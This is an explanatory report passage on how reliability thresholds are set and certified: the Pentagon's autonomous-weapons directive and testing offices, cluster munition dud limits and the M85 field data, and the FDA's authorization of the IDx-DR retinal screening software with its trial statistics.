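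According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's requirement for human judgment means that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they do not have to control it manually. If the directive requires only judgment, a commander might satisfy it by choosing the area and the hour and letting the weapon pick the targets. The restriction in OpenAI's contract depends on a requirement for human control, so it may forbid less than it appears to.

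### The testers

In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers check whether the weapon meets its specifications, fix what doesn't work, and test again. Michael's office oversees this stage for autonomous weapons. Operational testing then checks whether the weapon works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. A target-recognition program might identify 99% of vehicles correctly on a clear day at a test range, but do much worse when a tired sergeant uses it in rain on vehicles covered in branches.

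The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to evaluate their own weapons. For autonomous weapons under its oversight, DOT&E approves the test plans and judges whether the results give enough confidence that failures are sufficiently rare and limited. It also sets standards for collecting data after weapons are fielded, which makes it the Pentagon's closest equivalent to a post-market monitoring body.

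DOT&E is the closest thing in the procedure to an independent certifier, but its approval isn't required. It belongs to the working group that advises the three signatories, who can approve a weapon that DOT&E's director thinks is unready. DOT&E also oversees only major programs and others that it designates. A cheap drone that the Army buys in bulk may fall into neither category, in which case the Army is largely responsible for testing it.

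In May 2025, Hegseth also cut the office's staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that much of its work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, which may be true of some of it. But autonomous weapons need more testing than ordinary ones, because testers have to examine the weapon's choices as well as its aim, and repeat some of the work whenever the software changes. With half the staff, the office will have to rely more on what the services and manufacturers tell it.

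The military is meanwhile trying to field these weapons faster. In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programs. It is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If it succeeds, many more weapons will need testing. Programs also may not always follow existing rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 on projects that had departed from the Pentagon's own AI guidelines.

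### The lawyers

In a separate review, military lawyers decide whether a new weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. The Pentagon reviews weapons anyway under its own policy, which dates from 1974. Directive 3000.09 applies this policy to autonomous weapons, with a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding. The full review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, and changes to a weapon also need legal review.

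A legal review cannot replace a reliability threshold, because the laws of war set no maximum failure rate. They prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. A drone that attacked vehicles at random would clearly be illegal, but one that attacked the wrong vehicle 2% of the time might well be legal, since soldiers with rifles also hit the wrong people. Lawyers have no rule for deciding at what error rate between these two cases a drone becomes illegal.

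The lawyers also need test results. To decide whether troops can aim a weapon at a lawful target, they must know how often it hits one and in what surroundings. Commanders need the same figures. Before each attack, they must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they can't do that if nobody has measured the weapon's error rate. The most useful legal review of an autonomous weapon would probably approve it for stated conditions, such as open desert but not towns, and leave it to the commander to stay within them.

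### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is a standard engineering definition and does not set a threshold.

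The memorandum separates reliability from robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A drone that never makes a mistake in the desert is reliable there, but it may be useless or dangerous in snow. Wars rarely stay within the conditions that planners intended, so a certifier should want separate evidence of reliability and robustness.

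Trump gave the intelligence agencies and the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency, 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. White House officials were to review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. Standard methods would help a certifier compare two weapons that different contractors had tested, but they would not set the score a weapon needs to pass.

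Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and told him to review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed schedule for revision. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it could either tighten or loosen the rules, and the memorandum does not specify which. The new version must be consistent with a policy that calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points to a hint of the direction in Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use", which implied that the Department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

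Tan described the update as still pending in late July. By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public report that Hegseth had issued it. He may have issued it and told only the congressional defense committees, which the law requires the Department to notify of any change to the directive within 30 days. Unless a newer version exists, the 2023 rules still apply.

The memorandum also has clauses on suppliers, which address a concern familiar from the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for example to let a company's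 product go through testing.

The ban on unapproved changes helps certifiers because the supplier cannot quietly replace the model that passed the tests. The ban on blocking use is more problematic. If a supplier discovers after delivery that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers, it can warn the Department but cannot withdraw the model. The Department has good reason to want this ban, since a supplier that can switch off a weapon during a battle endangers the troops using it. But the ban leaves the Department as the only body able to stop a faulty system, so safety depends heavily on whether it acts on the supplier's warning.

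### Speed and caution

One argument for approving autonomous weapons quickly is that an autonomous drone can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs. The US government also argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a given weapon, more people on both sides will die the longer its approval takes.

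A former official whose office rewrote the directive under President Biden has complained in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, that much of the delay comes from misunderstanding. Many people in the Pentagon believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and such myths made the weapons harder to field. A clearer directive would fix this, and it need not be weaker. A numerical threshold could even speed up fielding, because developers could design to meet it instead of guessing what three senior officials will find acceptable.

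Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, urged caution in a letter to the Pentagon ten days after Trump signed the memorandum. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also pointed out that a single bad incident could lead an ally to restrict or end American access to its bases and airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough to analyze such risks.

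Gallego's point about adversaries is the hardest for advocates of speed to answer. It means that an error does harm beyond the people it kills, and that errors won't occur at random. Speed is easier to defend for weapons that shoot only at missiles or operate far from civilians and allies, and the directive already waives senior review for many of the defensive weapons in these groups.

### The Senate's alternative

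The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. In the summer of 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defense bill that would write the review of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also require the Department to report incidents and share details of its tests with Congress. If the bill became law, the Department could no longer drop the review by revising its directive, and legislators would see evidence that now stays inside the Pentagon.

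The disadvantage is that laws are slow to change. If Congress wrote a testing method into statute and engineers then found a better one, the Department might have to keep using the old one for years. Congress could avoid this by writing only the duties into law, such as setting a threshold before testing starts and reporting the result, and leaving the methods and numbers to the Department.

The committee's draft also calls for a repository of failures and near misses, which would provide evidence that testing before approval cannot. Suppose a drone attacks a friendly vehicle once in 10,000 missions, but once in 200 it locks on to one and then breaks off or its operator calls it back. After 1,000 missions the Army will probably have seen no attacks, which by the rule of three shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. It will also have seen about five near misses, enough to start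 looking for what those vehicles had in common. If a software update doubled the rate of near misses, the Army could notice the change long before a drone killed anyone.

A repository works only if people report to it. An operator who calls back a drone at the last second may not want to explain why he launched it, and a program office hoping for a larger order has little reason to report close calls. The Department would need to protect people who report, and to collect the drones' own logs so that it does not depend on what people remember or choose to disclose. It would also have to count the missions on which nothing went wrong, because 20 near misses in 100 missions is a far higher rate than 20 in 100,000.

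The proposals are not yet law. Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). It was still working on the defense bill at the start of December.

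## Cluster munitions and the one percent dud limit

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate for autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense once published one for cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. In 2008 the department announced that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The department dropped that deadline 13 months before it was due to take effect.

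### What one percent leaves behind

A submunition that lands without exploding is a dud. Its arming and firing sequence stopped partway, and a plow or a curious child can complete it years later. The United States bombed Laos heavily in the 1960s and 1970s, and Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that duds there still kill and maim farmers and children.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2% to 5%, while the people who clear the duds often report 10% to 30%. The table shows what different rates mean for a shell that carries 88 submunitions.

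| Dud rate | Duds from one shell | Duds from 1,000 shells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, the Pentagon's limit | 0.9 | 880 |
| 2.35%, the Pentagon's upper figure for shells it sent to Ukraine | 2.1 | about 2,070 |
| 14%, within the range that clearance workers report | 12.3 | about 12,300 |

The Pentagon's limit applies to the percentage of submunitions that fail to explode, but the danger to a village depends on how many duds are in its fields. A shell with nine submunitions and a 10% dud rate leaves about as many duds as a shell with 88 and a 1% rate. A limit on duds per shell would reflect the danger better, although an army might fire more shells if each carried fewer submunitions.

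A dud limit also does not protect people hit by submunitions that work. Mines Action Canada reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 through leftover duds, so perfect reliability would have spared only the 117. Over a longer period, duds cause most of the casualties because they keep killing after a war ends. They account for three-quarters of recorded casualties since the 1960s, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026).

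### A deadline the Pentagon set for itself

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates set the 1% rule in June 2008 and allowed no waivers after the deadline. Until then, forces could use less reliable cluster munitions with approval from a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations.

On November 30, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the rule. Commanders may use the old weapons in extreme situations to meet immediate needs, and the military keeps them until it has enough better ones. Shanahan set no new deadline. He argued that adversaries had become more capable and that budgets had underfunded replacements for several years. He and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific also cited a possible war with North Korea.

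Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap. He said keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap". The problem was mainly in the Army's artillery, which held about 80% of US cluster munitions by the Pentagon's estimate. The Air Force had already bought a bomb that met the limit.

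The Department had set the limit, tested the weapons, planned the replacements and wanted to keep using the old stock. Keeping the deadline would have reduced its own troops' firepower, while most of the harm from dropping it would fall on foreign civilians. By not funding replacements, the Department had also helped create the shortage it then cited as a reason for relief.

An independent certifier could not have sped up the technology and might also have granted an extension, but it could have demanded a new date and a funded plan in return. Shanahan kept the 1% limit only as a standard for new purchases. Even then, the Department may buy a cluster munition that misses the limit if it has "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

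### The limit on exports

Congress set its own limit in a spending law that President Obama signed in December 2009, and has renewed it since. The United States may not transfer cluster munitions if more than 1% of their submunitions remain unexploded "after arming" across the conditions in which an army would use them. The recipient must also agree not to use the munitions where civilians are known to be present.

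The Pentagon cannot repeal this limit with a memo, but a president can override it, as President Biden did in July 2023 to send cluster shells to Ukraine. He used a law that lets a president waive aid restrictions for the sake of US security. *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* (Basmaci and Chappell) counts at least seven such waivers for Ukraine. A waiver weakens a threshold less than rewriting the policy does, because the limit stays in force and the president has to justify each exception to Congress.

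Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said the shells had a dud rate below 2.35%, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. A rate of 2.35% would be more than twice the legal limit of 1%. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, from Norwegian People's Aid, puts a realistic rate for the submunitions at 20% or more, based on the group's experience clearing the same types elsewhere.

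The Biden administration argued mainly that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. It also relied on restrictions on how Ukraine used cluster shells, rather than on the shells' reliability. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them into populated urban areas, to record where it used them, and to clear the duds after the war. These promises were more credible than most because Ukraine was fighting on its own land and its own citizens would live among the duds.

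### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli bomblet, offers the best evidence on how far dud rates in tests can differ from those in war. If its impact fuse fails, a backup should detonate it about 15 seconds after it arms. In the 2000s many governments considered it the most reliable bomblet of its kind. When British forces fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74%. Norway tested 9,408 in 2006 and found 104 duds, or 1.11%. With a sample that large, the true rate in war was unlikely to be above about 1.3%, provided that conditions there resembled those in the test.

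King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined sites in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled with M85s during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. They worked out from the debris how many shells had opened over each site, multiplied by the 49 bomblets in a shell, and counted the duds on and under the ground. The three sites with good enough evidence for a firm figure had dud rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Across the three, 42 of 392 bomblets were duds, or about 11%.

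These figures rest on only eight shells, and some people thought no conclusion was possible without the firing records, which Israel had not released. The researchers also chose from sites where somebody had already reported duds. This excluded strikes that left none, which biases the rate upward.

If the true rate were 1% and duds occurred independently, a shell with 49 bomblets would leave no duds 61% of the time. The other 39% of shells would average about 1.3 duds each, so a survey of those shells alone would find a rate of about 2.6%. This selection bias could therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it unless duds were heavily concentrated in a few shells.

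A clearance group that briefly visited another M85 site estimated a lower rate, 1.5% to 3%, but expected a full search to find more duds. On the other hand, King and colleagues left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low, which would have raised the rate at one site from 12% to 25%. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading talks on a ban, so a skeptic might want another team to repeat it. Still, a true rate of 1% in Lebanon is very hard to reconcile with these counts.

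Several things probably caused the gap:

- **Spin.** The bomblet needs the shell's spin to arm, but too much spin damages its fuse. A stronger propellant charge spins the shell faster, and at the strongest charge in the Norwegian tests the dud rate rose to 1.47%. Some Israeli guns can use a stronger charge still, though King and colleagues did not know which charge Israel had used. They thought the angle at which the shell fell should not matter.
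- **Ground.** Norway fired onto flat, hard gravel, which sets off impact fuses well. Only 35 bomblets ever had to rely on the backup, and it failed in nine of them. The ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard too, so soil explains little of this particular gap. Mud, snow or thick vegetation would probably have made the result worse.
- **Age.** The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were older than those Norway tested. King and colleagues doubted that this mattered much. But about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means that both the impact fuse and the backup had failed. In Norway, only 9 of the 104 were. The two systems share one detonator, so a single bad detonator defeats both. Explosive parts deteriorate with time, so age may have mattered more than the researchers allowed.
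- **Crews.** Tired soldiers under pressure set fuses wrongly and handle shells roughly. Planners of a test can prevent most such mistakes.

A low published dud rate can also change how soldiers behave. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the M85's promised reliability had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with it in Iraq.

The dud rate also depends on what counts as a dud. The M85's manufacturer advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only duds that had armed. On that definition, only nine of Norway's 104 duds count, a rate of about 0.1%. The words "after arming" in the US export law seem to allow the same count, so the M85 could have passed easily on the Norwegian results.

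Norwegian researchers expected the unarmed duds to be safe. To imitate rough handling, they put 133 of them, from the M85 and a similar bomblet, into cement mixers for up to half an hour, and 32 exploded. A villager who finds a dud also has no easy way to tell whether it has armed.

### A ban by design

Norwegian People's Aid says that manufacturers' tests showing dud rates of about 1% persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy bomblets with a self-destruct backup. In 2004, the Norwegian government announced a 1% dud limit that would apply in any climate and on any terrain. Three years later, Norway was leading treaty negotiations, and the negotiators had to decide whether reliable cluster munitions should remain legal.

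Some governments wanted to exempt every bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, or every weapon with a dud rate below 1%. In parallel talks at the United Nations, Germany proposed a 1% limit that counted only "dangerous" duds. Opponents, among them Norway and Austria, argued against exempting the self-destruct bomblets. King and colleagues supplied much of the technical case:

- No practical test could imitate every kind of ground, weather and storage.
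- Each government would end up judging its own weapons, often on secret data.
- A 1% rate would still have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon, where Israel fired roughly four million submunitions.
- A dud limit would not protect civilians during the attack itself.
- A legal limit might make cluster munitions respectable and increase their use.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in May 2008, bans the weapons as a class and sets no maximum failure rate. It exempts a munition only if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. An inspector can check most of this without test-firing the munition. The limit on numbers also means that an exempt munition can leave at most nine duds, whatever its failure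 rate.

The disadvantage is that making a banned weapon more reliable does not make it legal. A shell with 49 small bomblets would be illegal even if none ever failed, while an exempt weapon could fail often without breaking the treaty. Negotiators accepted a less accurate rule so that governments could not satisfy it by running a favorable test.

The rule has worked well among the countries that accepted it. Mines Action Canada counts 112 parties, none of them confirmed to have used cluster munitions since joining, and says that 42 of them have destroyed 179 million submunitions. According to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), France withdrew a shell with 63 self-destructing submunitions in connection with signing.

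The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out of the negotiations and the treaty. US officials argued that one cluster munition can hit many targets and lets a small force fight a larger one. Without cluster munitions, they said, armies would fire more massed artillery and rockets and destroy more buildings, roads and power lines. They preferred to use technology to reduce the number of duds. The claim about artillery is worth taking seriously, because armies often have to fire several ordinary shells in place of one cluster shell. But whether it is true depends on how many ordinary shells replace each cluster shell and where they land, so it may hold for tanks in open country but not for a town.

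In March 2025, Lithuania, which fears a Russian attack, became the first country to leave the convention. Its defense minister had argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it will not use.

### The new American shell

In September 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a new cluster shell, the XM1208, from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The Intercept reports that the deal is worth $210 million and that each shell releases nine submunitions, which burst in the air. The design goal is a dud rate below 1%. In December 2025 the Army began looking for American factories that could make 30,000 shells a year. If the Army fired a full year's production at a 1% dud rate, it would leave about 2,700 duds.

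An Army spokesman told The Intercept that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. That policy also accepts munitions with "advanced features", so compliance does not by itself show that the dud rate is below 1%. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), with three other members of Congress, asked Hegseth in March for the dud rate and the test conditions. By the rule of three, firing 34 shells with no duds would be enough to show a rate below 1% on one type of ground, if the submunitions failed independently. The Army could repeat this test on mud, snow and sand, and publish the results.

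Old cluster munitions are still in circulation. In August 2026, the US government told Congress it was ready to let Türkiye send cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026). Korrespondent.net's *HRW вимагає заблокувати передачу Україні касетних боєприпасів* reported that the rockets and shells contain more than 10 million submunitions and had sat in Turkish depots for decades. If Ukraine fired them all, a 1% dud rate would leave at least 100,000 duds, and a 20% rate would leave at least two million.

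## The first autonomous diagnostic device approved in the United States

Unlike the Pentagon, which set its own dud limit and then released itself from it, a company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States must satisfy a separate regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On April 11, 2018, the FDA allowed an Iowa company, IDx, to sell IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. According to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018), it was the first device the agency had authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

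Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), more than 24,000 Americans lose some or all of their sight to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR allows the exam to be done in a family doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks that they are clear enough. Another looks for signs of disease, such as tiny hemorrhages, and combines them into a single result. The result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018).

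Before IDx-DR, clinicians used diagnostic software for advice and made the decision themselves. A few months earlier, the FDA had authorized Viz.AI, a stroke program that, according to Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, only highlights brain scans that may need a clinician's attention. A specialist who reads the same scan can catch some of the software's mistakes, and a licensed person is responsible for the diagnosis. Without this review, every mistake reaches the patient. But requiring a clinician to confirm each result would have defeated the purpose of IDx-DR, because many family doctors don't feel able to judge a retina. The FDA therefore needed to know how often the software was wrong on its own.

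### The trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the results and images until the trial ended.

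Professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes to establish who had the disease. Three experienced readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. They counted a patient as diseased if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or significant swelling near the center of the retina.

The trial had two main measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. The researchers had fixed goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance. Of the 198 patients with the disease, IDx-DR detected 173. Of the 621 without it, the software cleared 556. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%, and specificity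 was 90.7%, with an interval of 88.3% to 92.7%. (The adjustment mattered mainly for specificity. Partway through, the researchers had begun recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, which made the sample sicker than ordinary patients.)

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues think the clinic result was lower partly because beginners took the photographs and partly because the Wisconsin readers could see more than twice as much of the retina as the software. A regulator who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in the clinic it missed about 13.

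### Whether the software reached 85%

The best estimate of sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but the lower confidence limit was 81.8%, so IDx-DR may miss as many as 18% of cases, when the goal allowed 15%. For specificity, even the lower limit of 88.3% was well above the goal.

The formal statistical test used lower thresholds. The researchers had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and they did. They had planned for at least 149 patients with the disease, enough to give a program with a true sensitivity of 85% a good chance of passing. To rule out a sensitivity below 85%, IDx-DR would have had to detect about 179 of the 198 cases. With the sensitivity IDx-DR achieved, the trial would have needed roughly four times as many patients with the disease. A rule that demands "85% sensitivity" should specify whether the estimate or the lower confidence limit must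 reach 85%.

The researchers discussed the goals with the FDA and said the goals reflected expected enrollment and regulatory requirements. This explains what a trial of that size could show, but not why missing 15% of cases is acceptable and missing 20% is not. A human benchmark would have been easier to beat. In three earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is rough, but even the lower limit for IDx-DR is higher than all three figures.

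The software could not read the photographs of 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, even after staff had dilated the patients' pupils and tried again. The sensitivity and specificity figures exclude these patients, and the share who did get a result, 96.1%, was reported separately. Ten of the 33 had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity falls to 83% (173 of 208). If their doctors send them all to a specialist, 88% of the patients with the disease reach one (183 of 208). Under the label wording the FDA chose, doctors should retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

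Another 40 patients lacked a complete reference diagnosis. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. That would have missed the 85% goal but still ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75%.

### A thousand patients

Among the trial patients whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar, about one in five had the disease. The table shows what the trial's estimates imply for 1,000 patients with readable photographs, both at that prevalence and at a lower one.

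| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Cases caught | 174 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 26 | 6 |
| False referrals | 74 | 88 |
| Share of referred patients who have the disease | 70% | 33% |

A clinic with 200 cases would miss 36 of them instead of 26 if sensitivity were at its lower confidence limit. A false referral sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway.

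Whether 26 misses is a good result depends on what would have happened without the software. If fewer than half of the 200 patients would have had an eye exam, more than 100 cases would have gone unexamined. IDx-DR helps these patients most, but it could be worse than the exam someone already gets from a careful specialist every year.

### Why a miss is tolerable here

The FDA's decision summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, gives two main reasons for accepting that the device will miss some cases of retinopathy. The disease progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist about other conditions, who may notice the retinopathy.

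Repeat screenings are not independent trials; if they were, two in a row would miss fewer than 2% of cases. In a separate test, staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, and for 23 of them the software produced the same result every time. A patient whom IDx-DR misses one day would therefore probably be missed again the next day. A screening a year later is more useful because the disease may have become easier to see. In the trial, the software caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy, although by the exact version of the rule of three, a sample that small is still consistent with a miss rate of 17%.

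The safeguard also fails if patients don't come back. Many already skip their exams, and a negative result may persuade some that they can skip the next one.

Stroke and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill or disable a patient within hours, so advice to "screen again in 12 months" would be useless. If a stroke program missed 13% of cases and no doctor was checking, those patients would go untreated while treatment could still help. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite a study of a widely used sepsis warning program from the software company Epic, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Doctors who keep watching for sepsis themselves can limit the harm from such a program, but it would be very dangerous as the only check.

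Removing the clinician can also leave other eye diseases undetected, a risk that sensitivity does not measure. A specialist who looks for retinopathy may notice glaucoma, which IDx-DR is not designed to detect. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged cup in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them to a specialist. The label includes a warning that doctors should not take a negative result to mean the eye is healthy.

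### How the FDA controls a device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and class III covers the riskiest, such as heart valves. Makers of class III devices must usually provide their own evidence of safety and effectiveness to get premarket approval. Most class II devices take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

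IDx-DR had no existing equivalent, and the law puts new types of device in class III by default. The De Novo route lets the FDA move a new type into class I or II if it can control the risks. IDx applied on January 12, 2018, and three months later the FDA placed its software in class II, with "special controls" that also bind later devices of the same type. Makers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and provide training for operators. They also may not count several samples from one patient, such as images of both eyes, as independent without justification.

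| What the threshold must state | The IDx-DR decision |
| --- | --- |
| Kind of error | Missing more than mild retinopathy, or referring a patient who does not have it |
| Unit of exposure | Patients with the disease for misses; patients without it for false referrals |
| Maximum rate | 15% missed and 17.5% falsely referred, as best estimates |
| Confidence required | 97.5% that the rates are below 25% and 22.5% |
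| Operating conditions | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy; one model of camera |
| Certifier | The FDA, using a trial that the maker paid for |
| What brings the restriction back | A significant change to the software requires a new application; no set number of misses |

The special controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the goals can differ between products that screen for the same disease. Innolitics lists goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for AEYE-DS, a rival system that the FDA cleared in 2022. These goals allow more missed cases and fewer false referrals than those for IDx-DR. AEYE-DS scored about 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in its trial, so it would also have met the higher sensitivity goal for IDx-DR.

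IDx also had to specify in advance how large a change to the software would require a new 510(k) application. When the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, updated the algorithm, it tested the new version on data from the original trial. The FDA cleared the update in June 2022, with a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics. Reusing trial data spares a company from recruiting hundreds of new patients for every update, but a developer who keeps testing on the same images can end up with software that works better on those images than on new patients. The company needed more evidence for a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera, so it ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes.

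Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a maker can also ask the FDA to authorize a "predetermined change control plan". The plan states which changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and what results the new version must achieve. The maker can then release updates that stay within the plan without applying again. This is a good way to handle frequent updates, because the maker and the FDA agree on the threshold before either knows how the new version performs.

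After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps a public database of reports. Makers can recall a faulty product, and the FDA can order a recall if a maker refuses and the danger is serious. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. These early recalls suggest that testing before clearance misses some problems that appear quickly in use. The 6% figure is not a rate of dangerous failures, because a recall can be as minor as a software correction.

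This kind of monitoring works poorly for missed retinopathy because the patient goes home with a negative result and nobody looks at the photographs again. If the patient's sight fails three years later, few people will connect it with the screening. A better system would send a random sample of negative results to human readers. At the 20% prevalence in the table, about 35 of every 1,000 negative results would be misses, so readers who checked 300 would expect to find about 10.

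### The evidence behind other AI devices

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Few have evidence as good as the IDx-DR trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered clinical trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to carry out daily activities. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

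The other devices may still have been tested. A company can measure accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial, and the researchers note that the FDA sees reports that the public does not. Their category of patient outcomes is also strict. It would exclude the IDx-DR trial, which measured whether the software recognized a disease, not whether patients kept their sight. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes when the disease has an effective treatment. It is a weaker substitute when a program predicts which patients will get worse, because a correct prediction helps only if doctors can act on it.

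*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of cleared orthopedic AI devices reported no clinical testing. Their makers relied on similarity to an earlier device, which the 510(k) route allows. This can make sense for a new screw with the same shape and metal as an old one. But two programs that do the same job can fail on entirely different patients, so the old program's record is weak evidence of the new one's error rate.

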